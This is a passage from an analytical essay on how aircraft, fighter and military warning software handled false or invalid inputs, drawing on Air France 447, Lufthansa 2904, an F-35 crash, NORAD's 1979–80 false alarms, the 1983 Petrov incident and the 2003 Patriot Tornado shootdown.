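The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. So the crew had part of the diagnosis, but according to the BEA they never connected it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

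The left airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but the effects of the disconnection lasted longer. The autopilot becomes available again once the computers have two consistent speeds, but it stays off until a pilot presses the button. The guidance bars come back automatically after about a second, in a mode that directs the pilot to hold a vertical speed. If they return during an unintended climb, they may guide the pilot to continue it. Air France crews were supposed to switch the bars off if they weren't following them, but this crew left them on.

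An autopilot should not respond to a false speed reading, as the one on the Ethiopian Airlines flight did, but it need not give up control either. Airbus had already taken this approach with the engines. When the automatic throttle disconnects by itself, the thrust stays at its last value until a pilot moves the levers or presses a button. An autopilot could similarly hold the last good pitch and keep the wings level for a minute, using inertial instruments that ice on the probes does not affect. This would be a poor way to fly for long, and turbulence might make the speed drift. But it would have covered most of the time that the speeds were wrong and given the copilots time to find the checklist.

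### Why lowering the nose brought the stall warning back

In alternate law, the A330 still warns of a stall with a voice calling "STALL, STALL" and a cricket sound. The computers compare the highest valid angle-of-attack reading with a threshold that falls as the Mach number rises. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below that threshold.

False airspeeds can delay this warning even when no one has silenced it. The computers set the threshold using the highest valid Mach number. If none is valid, they use the threshold for flight below Mach 0.3, which is the highest they have, so the warning comes later in a fast aircraft that has lost all its Mach readings.

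At 02:10:51 the warning began sounding continuously, with the angle of attack at about 6 degrees. The pilot flying kept pulling back. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. The captain returned to the cockpit at about 02:11:42, and the warning stopped within seconds. It had sounded for 54 seconds. By then the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute, and its angle of attack was above 40 degrees.

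A validity test had stopped the stall warning. When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat every angle-of-attack reading as invalid, and the warning cannot sound. The vanes that measure this angle need moving air to line them up, so when an aircraft is taxiing slowly they can point in almost any direction. The BEA says the test exists largely to prevent spurious warnings.

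The test works only if a low measured speed means that little air is moving past the vanes. This isn't true in a deep stall, when the air meets the aircraft from well below the nose. Forward-facing pitot probes cannot capture the full pressure of that air, so they measure much less than the true speed.

The last values on the flight recorder show how much air could be moving past a stalled aircraft. It was travelling over the sea at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 feet a minute, which is about 108 knots. Ignoring the wind, its speed along its path was

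√(107² + 108²) ≈ 152 knots,

at about 45 degrees below the horizon. Its nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, so the angle of attack was roughly 61 degrees. That is more than enough air to turn a vane.

The full rule for the warning was therefore:

warn if angle of attack > threshold **and** at least one measured airspeed ≥ 60 knots.

As the stall deepens, the first condition becomes more true and the second can become false. The warning then depends on the aircraft's state as follows:

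| State of the aircraft | Measured airspeed | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| Deep stall, nose held up | Below 60 knots | Silent |
| Still stalled, nose coming down | 60 knots or more | Sounds |
| Recovered | Normal | Silent |

Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. On Flight 447, doing this would bring the airspeed readings back above 60 knots and set off the stall warning, while raising the nose again could silence it. To recover, the crew would have had to keep pushing the nose down while the warning sounded, until the angle of attack fell below the warning threshold.

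In the one clear instance in the recordings, the pilot flying pushed the nose down about half a minute after the warning stopped. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. Every valid angle-of-attack reading after that was above 35 degrees, so the aircraft never came close to recovering.

It is harder to say how much the logic misled the crew. The pilots had not responded to 54 seconds of continuous warning and never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The Flight Safety Foundation says they either believed the warnings were spurious or mistook the shaking of the airframe for a sign of flying too fast. The warning stopped after the aircraft had stalled, so the silence cannot have caused the stall, and the BEA's list of causes is mostly about what the crew did and failed to recognise. The silence probably mattered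 most to the captain, who came in seconds before it began and had to work out what was happening without a steady stall warning or valid airspeeds. The A330 also did not display the angle of attack to the pilots.

Flying magazine reported that the BEA recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds. In a pilots' forum discussion about whether regulators had already dealt with the problem (Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe, 2012), Owain Glyndwr cited a European certification rule that he said dated from after the accident. It requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack has fallen back to about where the warning began. Under that rule, a loss of valid data could no longer end the warning, because the loss doesn't show that the wing has stopped stalling.

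### Lufthansa 2904: brakes that would not start

A stall warning only informs the pilots, but software can also block their actions. On 14 September 1993, the software of a Lufthansa A320 landing at Warsaw blocked the systems used to stop the aircraft, and the crew could not override it.

The flight had come from Frankfurt with 70 people on board. Heavy rain was falling, and controllers had warned of *wind shear*, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction. The pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed in wind shear, and lowered the right wing to counter a crosswind. But the wind had shifted to a tailwind, which added about 18 knots to their ground speed at touchdown. The right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots.

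An A320 has three ways to slow down after landing. *Ground spoilers* are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. *Thrust reversers* redirect air from the engines forwards. The wheels also have brakes. The software had a separate test for each:

| Device | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main landing-gear struts compressed, **or** the wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
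| Thrust reversers | Both main struts compressed |
| Wheel brakes, in their primary mode | Wheels on both sides turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

A *strut* is the shock absorber in a landing-gear leg. Each one needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress far enough.

The right strut compressed when the right wheels touched down, but the left strut did not compress until nine seconds later. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* attributes the delay to a very light touchdown and a left strut that had not compressed enough for the computer to register a landing. Meanwhile, the pilots had selected full reverse thrust and tried the wheel brakes. When the brakes did nothing, the pilot flying asked his colleague to help.

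Part of the logic was circular. The aircraft was moving so fast that its wings were still carrying much of its weight. The spoilers would have removed that lift, but they could not rise until the weight was on the wheels. They could also have risen if the wheels on both sides had been rolling fast enough, but the left wheels were not yet firmly on the runway.

The aircraft covered 755 metres in those nine seconds. The spoilers and reversers then came on, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left strut compressed. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots, struck an embankment 90 metres beyond it and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

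By a rough calculation, the A320 might just have stopped on the runway without the delay. An aircraft slowing at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Between the left strut's compression and the end of the runway, the A320 slowed by an average of about 1.9 metres per second every second. At that rate, it would have stopped from 170 knots in about 2,000 metres, and it had 2,030 metres left when the right wheels touched. The margin is too thin to be sure, because braking on a wet runway is not constant.

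The crew could have avoided the problem. The left strut compressed once the airspeed had dropped to 136 knots, close to the roughly 130 knots at which an A320 of that weight should land. At a normal touchdown speed, both struts would probably have taken the weight much sooner. The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and found that the pilots could and should have abandoned the landing. They added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its brakes, and that the crew could not override the lockout on the spoilers and reversers even in an emergency.

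Airbus had good reason to include a lockout. In May 1991, a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. Without a lockout, a pilot could mistakenly deploy the reversers in flight and cause the same disaster.

However, the harm from a false "on ground" indication depends heavily on height. Spoilers that deploy when the aircraft is a foot or two above the runway cause a hard landing, but at cruising altitude they could cause a loss of control. The Lufthansa aircraft's radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, read between zero and two feet throughout the nine seconds. If the software had accepted one compressed strut plus a radio altimeter reading near zero, it would have released the spoilers at once and still kept them locked in flight.

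### The F-35 that registered a landing in the air

An American F-35A fighter crashed after its software made the opposite error about the ground. The aircraft was flying from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska on 28 January 2025. Pacific Air Forces published the investigation's report on 26 August that year, according to The Aviationist's *Hydraulic Fluid Contamination and Ice Buildup Led to January F-35A Crash* (2025). A press release from the base, 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash*, summarises the sequence:

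1. Water had contaminated the hydraulic fluid in the landing gear. It froze, and the nose gear did not retract properly.
2. The pilot ran through several checklists and held a conference call with engineers while still flying.
3. The pilot tried to centre the nose gear and failed. These attempts included two touch-and-go landings, in which the wheels meet the runway briefly before the aircraft climbs away.
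4. Ice formed inside the struts of the main landing gear during the attempts, and the struts no longer extended fully.
5. All the valid *weight-on-wheels* sensors then indicated that the aircraft was on the ground.
6. The aircraft switched to its flight control law for use on the ground and became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected successfully.

A weight-on-wheels sensor can detect an aircraft's weight indirectly, from the position of a landing gear strut, which compresses under the weight and extends when the aircraft leaves the ground. This method assumes that only weight can keep a strut from extending, but the ice did so too.

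The pilot could still move the stick, but the software's effect was close to blocking his commands. In flight, a fly-by-wire fighter's computers constantly adjust its control surfaces to produce the movement the pilot asks for. On the ground, the wheels hold the aircraft steady and much of that correction is unnecessary, or even unhelpful, so designers use different rules there. Once the F-35 had switched to its ground rules, the computers no longer turned the pilot's stick movements into controlled flight.

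In this common-cause failure, all the valid sensors agreed, so only a different kind of evidence could have exposed the error. Airspeed alone would have been ambiguous, since an aircraft that has just touched down is still moving fast. Height above the ground would have been a good way to tell whether the aircraft was in the air or on the ground.

The Lufthansa and F-35 accidents show opposite risks in how software detects a landing. If the test is too easy to meet, the software may take away flight controls in the air, and if it is too strict, the software may withhold the brakes on a runway. Designers can use a different test for each function. The test for releasing the spoilers can be fairly lenient near the ground, because releasing them too late can kill people, while releasing them two feet too early rarely would. Switching a fighter out of its flight control law in the air can destroy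 it within seconds, so that change should require more evidence than the position of its struts.

### Why rare events look like faults

Any test of whether data are valid depends on an assumption about what can happen, which engineers base on normal operation and the failures they have foreseen. The test rejects readings from broken sensors, but it also rejects true readings from aircraft in a state that nobody expected.

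In an invented example, faulty sensors produce a certain extreme reading 100 times over 10 million flights, and a real emergency produces it once. Software that always rejects the reading is right about 99% of the time but misses the one real emergency. Always rejecting it may be acceptable for MCAS, but probably not for a stall warning, because a false warning is usually a distraction and a missed one can be fatal.

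Such a test can look better in service than it is. Nearly every rejection that engineers examine will turn out to come from a faulty sensor, so they grow more confident in the veto, even though they may have no examples of the event it would miss. This applies to any veto on rare events, including one that stops a weapon from firing.

The likelihood that a reading is true also depends on the situation. A high angle-of-attack reading is almost certainly meaningless on a taxiway, but very likely to be true at 35,000 feet after nearly a minute of stall warning. The A330's 60-knot test did not distinguish between these cases. A better test could have ruled out taxiing by using what the computers had recorded a few seconds earlier, when the aircraft was high above the ocean.

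The rule that Owain Glyndwr cited avoids this mistake, but the alarm may never stop if a broken vane sticks at a high reading. Pilots of the 737 MAX can now silence a false stick shaker with a circuit breaker. They can get that decision wrong too, but they can check the other instruments first, and they will know that the warning is off.

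## How have military systems handled false inputs?

Missile warning is the extreme case of a rare event that looks like a fault. No country has launched a large nuclear missile attack on another, so every alarm of one has been false. Officers who receive an alarm still have to treat it as possibly real, and may have only minutes to decide.

Official records describe four false inputs in some detail. American warning screens falsely showed Soviet missiles in November 1979 and June 1980, and a Soviet screen falsely showed American missiles in September 1983. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery mistook a British jet for a missile and shot it down.

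### How American officers received a warning

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, judged whether missiles were heading for North America. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated that year's false alarms, describes how it worked. Satellites looked for the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup centre in Maryland.

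The satellites, and the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data straight to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's analysis with readings that had not passed through NORAD's computers. The radars that watched for land-based missiles reported only to NORAD.

When something odd appeared, the duty officers held a *missile display conference*. If the threat might be real, a *threat assessment conference* brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference. Real objects set off two of those alarms, a rocket body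 falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles, and the other two came from NORAD's own computers.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. NORAD had been testing a new computer system with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulated data reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, rejects that account because nobody could explain how the data had reached the display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander told the head of the Air Force that tests had failed to reproduce the fault (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

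Engineers had written the scenario to resemble an attack, so the data would have passed most plausibility checks. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that operators had not seen a false warning like this before. The system handled the simulation as it was designed to handle a real warning, and automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

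People rejected the alarm because the sensors did not support it. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that White House aide Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded. Within a minute, officials at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites were working normally and showing no launches. The radars showed nothing either, although NORAD's display had more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. According to Brown, officers judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. (A headline from the National Security Archive gives eight minutes and, as printed, has NORAD concluding that an attack was under way. That contradicts Brown's memo, and a missing "no" is the likeliest explanation.)

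By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, reports that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had done so. The memo is probably the better evidence because Brown wrote it within two weeks of the alarm, though he was also defending his own department.

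The alarm may have reached senior officials before the correction did. Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later became defense secretary, wrote that a caller woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so the details are second-hand. If his account is roughly right, the president was almost told of an attack when people elsewhere could already see evidence against it.

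Brown concluded that the overall system had worked, which was true as far as nuclear weapons were concerned. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Moving the tests out of Cheyenne Mountain was a better remedy than programming the live computers to recognise a simulation, because data from a good simulation is hard to distinguish from real data.

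### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

The next false alarms had a much simpler cause, a faulty chip costing less than half a dollar. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random.

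The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the backup centre's showed 9,000. The numbers disappeared after about six seconds, and nobody raised an alert. The fault returned on 3 June and lasted much longer. Russian strategic nuclear forces (2023), a website run by the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructs the timeline from declassified records that do not always agree.

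| Eastern time | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 02:29 | With SAC's screen clear, the crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
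| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports no confidence in the warning |
| 02:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

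Officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. They told Hart and Goldwater that the sensors showed nothing, that the numbers did not develop as a real attack would, and that different posts were seeing different attacks. At one point, the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed. Random errors like these are easier to recognise than the 1979 simulation, which was internally consistent.

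NORAD's staff could not see the false numbers on their own screen because their data arrived by another route. The numbers appeared only at the other posts, so NORAD, which was responsible for judging the warning, had to learn by telephone what its own computers were sending out.

Ending the alarm took more than half an hour, which is hard to explain if everyone knew it was false. Hart and Goldwater report that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the rules of the time, such a conference also triggered precautions, and the Pacific command post took off as a result. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for calling the conference. He suspects that the officers' checklists gave them no way to record that they simply did not trust the machine.

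NORAD next installed a software trap to catch a repeat of the error, and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the faulty part. On 6 June, the false missile warnings recurred. The trap failed to identify them, and SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines. This alert lasted 17 minutes, although NORAD had rejected the warning almost at once.

Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's response as prudent, because bombers on the ground have only a few minutes to escape and starting an engine does not commit anyone to an attack. That is a good argument for a low threshold on 3 June, but a weaker one for 6 June, when SAC had just learned that its display could show missiles that did not exist. SAC's procedure treated another symptom of the same fault as a new event, as the original MCAS did after each reset.

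### What message checking would have caught

GAO blamed the June alarms partly on too few software checks on outgoing messages. Even a simple check, such as a *parity bit*, might have caught many of these errors. A parity bit is an extra bit that the sender adds to make the number of 1s even. In binary code, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so a single wrong bit turns one into the other. That error makes the number of 1s odd, so the receiver can detect it.

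However, a parity check misses any change that flips two bits, so a 6 (0110) or a 9 (1001) in place of a zero would pass. The false displays included 9,000 missiles on 28 May and, at the Pentagon, 6 missiles on 6 June. Podvig notes that a chip inserting twos does not fully explain these numbers.

A *cyclic redundancy check* detects errors much more reliably. The sender performs a kind of long division on the whole message and transmits the message with the remainder attached. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. With a 16-bit remainder, a randomly garbled message has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

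Both methods detect only damage that happens after the sender calculates the check. The faulty chip was in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. If that equipment had inserted the twos before calculating the remainder, the command posts would have received a wrong number with a correct check, the same problem as the "valid erroneous" readings on the 737 MAX. NORAD needed to compare the finished message with the data the warning computers produced.

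It made several changes along these lines:

- New programs followed each message through its preparation and confirmed that the output matched the input. NORAD also added parity and cyclic redundancy checks.
- A new display at NORAD showed what the other posts were receiving.
- The routine line check no longer had a space for the number of missiles. If a message with missile numbers did go out, an alarm sounded at NORAD.
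- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

Changing the format of the line check was probably the most valuable of these changes. If the message contains no missile count, a faulty chip that writes twos into it cannot easily create a false attack warning, even if the error checks miss the fault. Boeing's cap on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total has a similar advantage.

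For most alerts, SAC now in effect required both to agree, where either had been enough before. It accepted a greater risk of reacting late to a real attack in return for fewer false alarms.

Secretary of Defense Brown was less reassured than he had been in November. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. He later reported that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. The chip is still the most likely cause, since engineers traced the fault to it and the alarms had followed the equipment it was part of. In 1985, GAO found that NORAD had dealt with the problems behind earlier false reports, but that false reports had continued.

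### September 1983: sunlight over Montana

The Soviet alarm began with a real sensor signal. Oko, a recently deployed Soviet satellite system, watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, one of its satellites reported a launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then four more.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably happened. The satellites viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, close to the edge of the Earth, so sunlight scattering off the ground or low clouds would pass through a great deal of air, which would absorb much of the infrared light. But that night the satellite, the missile field and the sun lined up. High clouds above Malmstrom could have acted like mirrors and reflected a bright beam into the sensor through less air. As the light caught different clouds,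 the system counted more launches. This is the researchers' best guess, and it fits the geometry well.

The software mistook the light for missile launches. According to *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (Russian strategic nuclear forces, 2022), the designers took pride in letting computers rather than people make that assessment, and the alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the satellite centre that night, told his superiors by telephone that the alarm was false. He later recalled taking about five minutes to decide.

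Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false, some better than others. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists three: the reported attack was too small, he distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing.

The small size of the reported attack was evidence that the alarm was false. Petrov had learned to expect an American first strike to be massive, because a few missiles would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. Consistent with this, Podvig (2002) later judged in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the equipment could detect a massive attack but was unreliable for single launches. Yet Petrov was lucky that the false attack was small, because the number of missiles reported depended on how sunlight hit the clouds. If the satellite had reported a hundred launches, the same reasoning would have supported the alarm,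 as it would have with the American simulation in 1979.

Petrov also had good reason to distrust Oko. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the system's programs, and reports that it had entered service before it was fully ready. Someone who knew Oko less well might have trusted it more, so it was fortunate that Petrov was on duty. But his distrust couldn't distinguish a false alarm from a true one, because he would have had the same doubts during a real attack.

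If he decided within five minutes, he could learn very little from the lack of radar detections. Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they had risen above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact in a flight of about 30 minutes. For the first several minutes, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not the missiles existed. The lack of detections became good evidence later, when real missiles should have come into view.

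Petrov was right, on evidence that favoured his conclusion without proving it. It is more doubtful that he prevented a nuclear war. Podvig argues that he probably did not, because at least three higher command centres would have examined the alarm, and Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before retaliating. An unchallenged alarm might at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command that made a later launch possible. Podvig had earlier helped write the more dramatic 2000 account, which calls the incident "all but disastrous". His later argument is more persuasive because he explains what the alarm could and could not set in motion. He admits, however, that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

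### Two kinds of physics

Hart and Goldwater describe *dual phenomenology*, the use of two physically different types of sensor to confirm an attack, as a fundamental feature of the American system. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects radio waves reflected off a solid object.

This combines evidence in the same way as "both must agree", but the two sensors are less likely to fail together in the way that the frozen vanes on the XL Airways A320 did. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it does not produce the radar track of a warhead. Radars can also give false alarms. In 1960, an American radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after detecting echoes from the moon. A satellite looking for rocket motors would not have confirmed the attack.

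The Soviet Union's remedy after 1983 was less thorough. In 1984 it apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that two satellites could watch the American missile fields from very different angles. The sun cannot dazzle both at once, which removes the cause of Petrov's alarm. But both satellites look for the same kind of signal, so a software error that misreads heat could affect both.

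Dual phenomenology, like any rule that requires two sensors to agree, misses more real events. It also adds a delay that comparing two angle-of-attack vanes does not, because the second sensor cannot report until later. The Soviet Union built its satellites to increase its warning time from about 15 minutes to about 30, and leaders who wait for the radars give up most of that gain. A sensible compromise is to let the satellites alone start reversible precautions and to require both satellites and radars for anything more serious. Even that may leave almost no time if a submarine fires missiles from near the coast.

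In both American alarms, NORAD's computers introduced the error, not the sensors. The satellites and radars helped because SAC and the Pentagon had direct lines to some of them. If every reading had passed through the faulty equipment, the officers could have seen the same false number despite having two types of sensor.

It was also partly luck that the sensors detected no launches. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these alarms, argues that they could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. The submarine launches of March 1980 came less than three months before the June alarms. Officers would have found it harder to reject the false numbers if the satellites had detected real rocket motors the same night.

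Russia may now find dual phenomenology hard to maintain. The *Early warning* archive of Russian strategic nuclear forces reported in March 2025 that the country seemed to have only three warning satellites left, and in December that the satellite part of the system was "not in good shape". A few days later, Podvig suggested that the satellites might still be working. Without them, Russia would depend on its radars, with less warning and no infrared data to check them against.

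### March 2003: a Tornado with the wrong label

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

The radar had tracked a real aircraft, but the battery's computer then misclassified the Tornado as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. Patriot classified objects by their flight profile and other evidence, such as whether they replied to an electronic request for identification. A Tornado descending towards an airfield near the battery could look like a missile diving at the radar.

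The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, thought the criteria were much too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but the battery needed to recognise only the far smaller number that Iraq might have. Broad criteria make the system less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile, but they also match more friendly aircraft.

*Identification friend or foe* (IFF) should have prevented the mistake. The battery sends a coded signal, and a device on a friendly aircraft sends back the right answer. The Patriot crew had no codes for one of the two modes available, and the Tornado did not reply in the other, which was encrypted. The board thought the aircraft's IFF equipment had probably failed, perhaps without any warning to its crew.

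A missing reply is poor evidence of hostility, because a missile and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder both fail to answer. In this case, a single failure caused harm in two ways, as the false vane readings had on the 737 MAX. It removed the signal that would have identified the Tornado as friendly, and it helped the Tornado meet the criteria for a missile.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming towards them, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also lacked a wider picture of the air traffic around them, which the board believed might have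 helped them recognise the Tornado.

It also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was about to change. This doesn't show that waiting was the better rule, since a crew that waits when a real anti-radiation missile is coming may lose its radar and perhaps be killed. The better remedy was to give the crew stronger evidence before that last minute began.

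The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly, as it had in earlier training exercises, and that American air-defence systems shared much less information than people tended to assume. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but most of the aircraft over Iraq were friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support them.

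More control would have helped this crew only if it had come with more information. A person had approved the shot that killed Main and Williams, so by Scharre's classification the crew were "in the loop". That should have made them a stronger safeguard than the MAX pilots, who could act only after MCAS had started. But they were judging a label the computer had already chosen, and they had little other information to check it against.

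### Where the contrary evidence went

In all these cases, the software passed on the false input. The cases differ mainly in where people could find evidence against it and whether that evidence reached them before the system did something irreversible.

| Case | Evidence against the false input | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Officers saw it within a minute and rejected the alarm |
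| NORAD, June 1980 | The sensors showed nothing, and the screens disagreed | Officers saw it within minutes but took half an hour to end the alert |
| Oko, 1983 | The attack was implausibly small | Petrov noticed and reported a false alarm |
| Patriot, 2003 | Other units had a wider picture of air traffic | The crew could not see it and fired |
| 737 MAX crashes | The other vane was working | MCAS did not use it |
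| XL Airways 888T | One vane was working, and the calculated weights disagreed | The crew missed an obscure message about the weights |

The nuclear warning officers had two advantages over the Patriot crew and the MAX pilots. Many of them could check a sensor reading that the fault had not affected, and the alarm did not control the weapons. In June 1980 the alarm led crews to start engines and one aircraft to take off unnecessarily, but senior people would have had to take many more steps before anyone launched an attack. MCAS, by contrast, moved the tail as soon as its conditions were met, and the Patriot crew had to make only one decision to fire a missile after the system labeled a target.

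This makes the nuclear officers' performance weaker evidence for human judgment in general. They did well with good information and a system that allowed them time. Podvig draws a similar lesson from June 1980, when operators gave a great deal of weight to a screen of random numbers even though they had satellite and radar data showing no attack. He therefore doubts that having a person in the loop guarantees much, particularly if what the screen showed came from software so complex that even NORAD could not explain its output.

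The aviation cases support his doubt, since the crew of Air France 447 did not respond to a correct stall warning. Whether a person stops a false input or ignores a true one depends heavily on what else that person can see and how much time remains.

### Which alarms leave a record

These cases are too few to show that people reliably catch false nuclear alarms. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had placed no confidence in any of them. If the chance of wrongly accepting each alarm were *f*, the probability of rejecting all seven would be (1 − *f*)⁷, which stays above 5% until *f* reaches about 0.35. The record would therefore not be very surprising even if officers accepted one false alarm in three.

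Even that calculation holds only if a failure would have appeared in the list. If officers had accepted a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, a White House memo about it might never have been written or declassified. Surviving records will therefore tend to show false alarms that somebody caught, however good or bad the system was.

Small errors are missing from the record too. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that its computers or communications sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody logged these incidents before June 1980. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that people's complacency about them disturbed him.

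The records for Patriot and for airliners have the opposite bias, toward failures. A crash leaves physical evidence, and a government investigates it. A crew that doubts a false missile symbol and holds its fire may leave only a log entry, and neither Patriot inquiry set out to count such crews.

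## What is different about a military trigger?

The redesigned MCAS switches off when its two vanes disagree, and the aircraft keeps flying. Engineers call this a *safe default*, a state a system can fall back to when its inputs are unreliable. Most remedies for the 737 MAX depend on having one. A missile warning system may not have one, which limits what its designers can borrow from airliners.

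### When switching off is dangerous

Suppose a warning system shut down whenever its sensors disagreed. One bad sensor could never cause an alarm, but the country would have no warning of a real attack until somebody repaired the fault. An enemy who could make one sensor fail could also choose when the system shut down.

A silent warning system may not reassure leaders either. In *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* (2023), a set of informal research notes from Rethink Priorities, Oliver Guest suggests that leaders who already fear an attack might suspect that hackers had disabled the system. The lack of a warning could then lead them to order a strike.

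Nuclear forces have to meet two requirements, which the political scientist James Johnson calls the "always-never" criteria in Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. The weapons must always be ready when a legitimate authority orders their use, and they must never be used by accident or without authority. A missed attack threatens the first requirement and a false alarm threatens the second, whereas for MCAS only a false alarm was a serious danger.

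How much a country loses by ignoring an alarm depends on whether enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. If they would, its leaders can wait until the attack has proved real before retaliating. Missiles in silos are easier to find and destroy, and Guest notes that relying on them pushes a country towards launching on warning.

He describes the Soviet Dead Hand system as partly a safety measure, though he says the sources on it conflict. Officers in a protected bunker could order retaliation after an attack, so Soviet leaders had less need to trust early warning or decide quickly. A country can therefore get close to a safe default by changing its forces rather than its warning software.

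### Actions that nobody can reverse

A pilot can move a stabilizer back, as the Lion Air captain did more than twenty times, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Rechecking the evidence is therefore useful only before launch.

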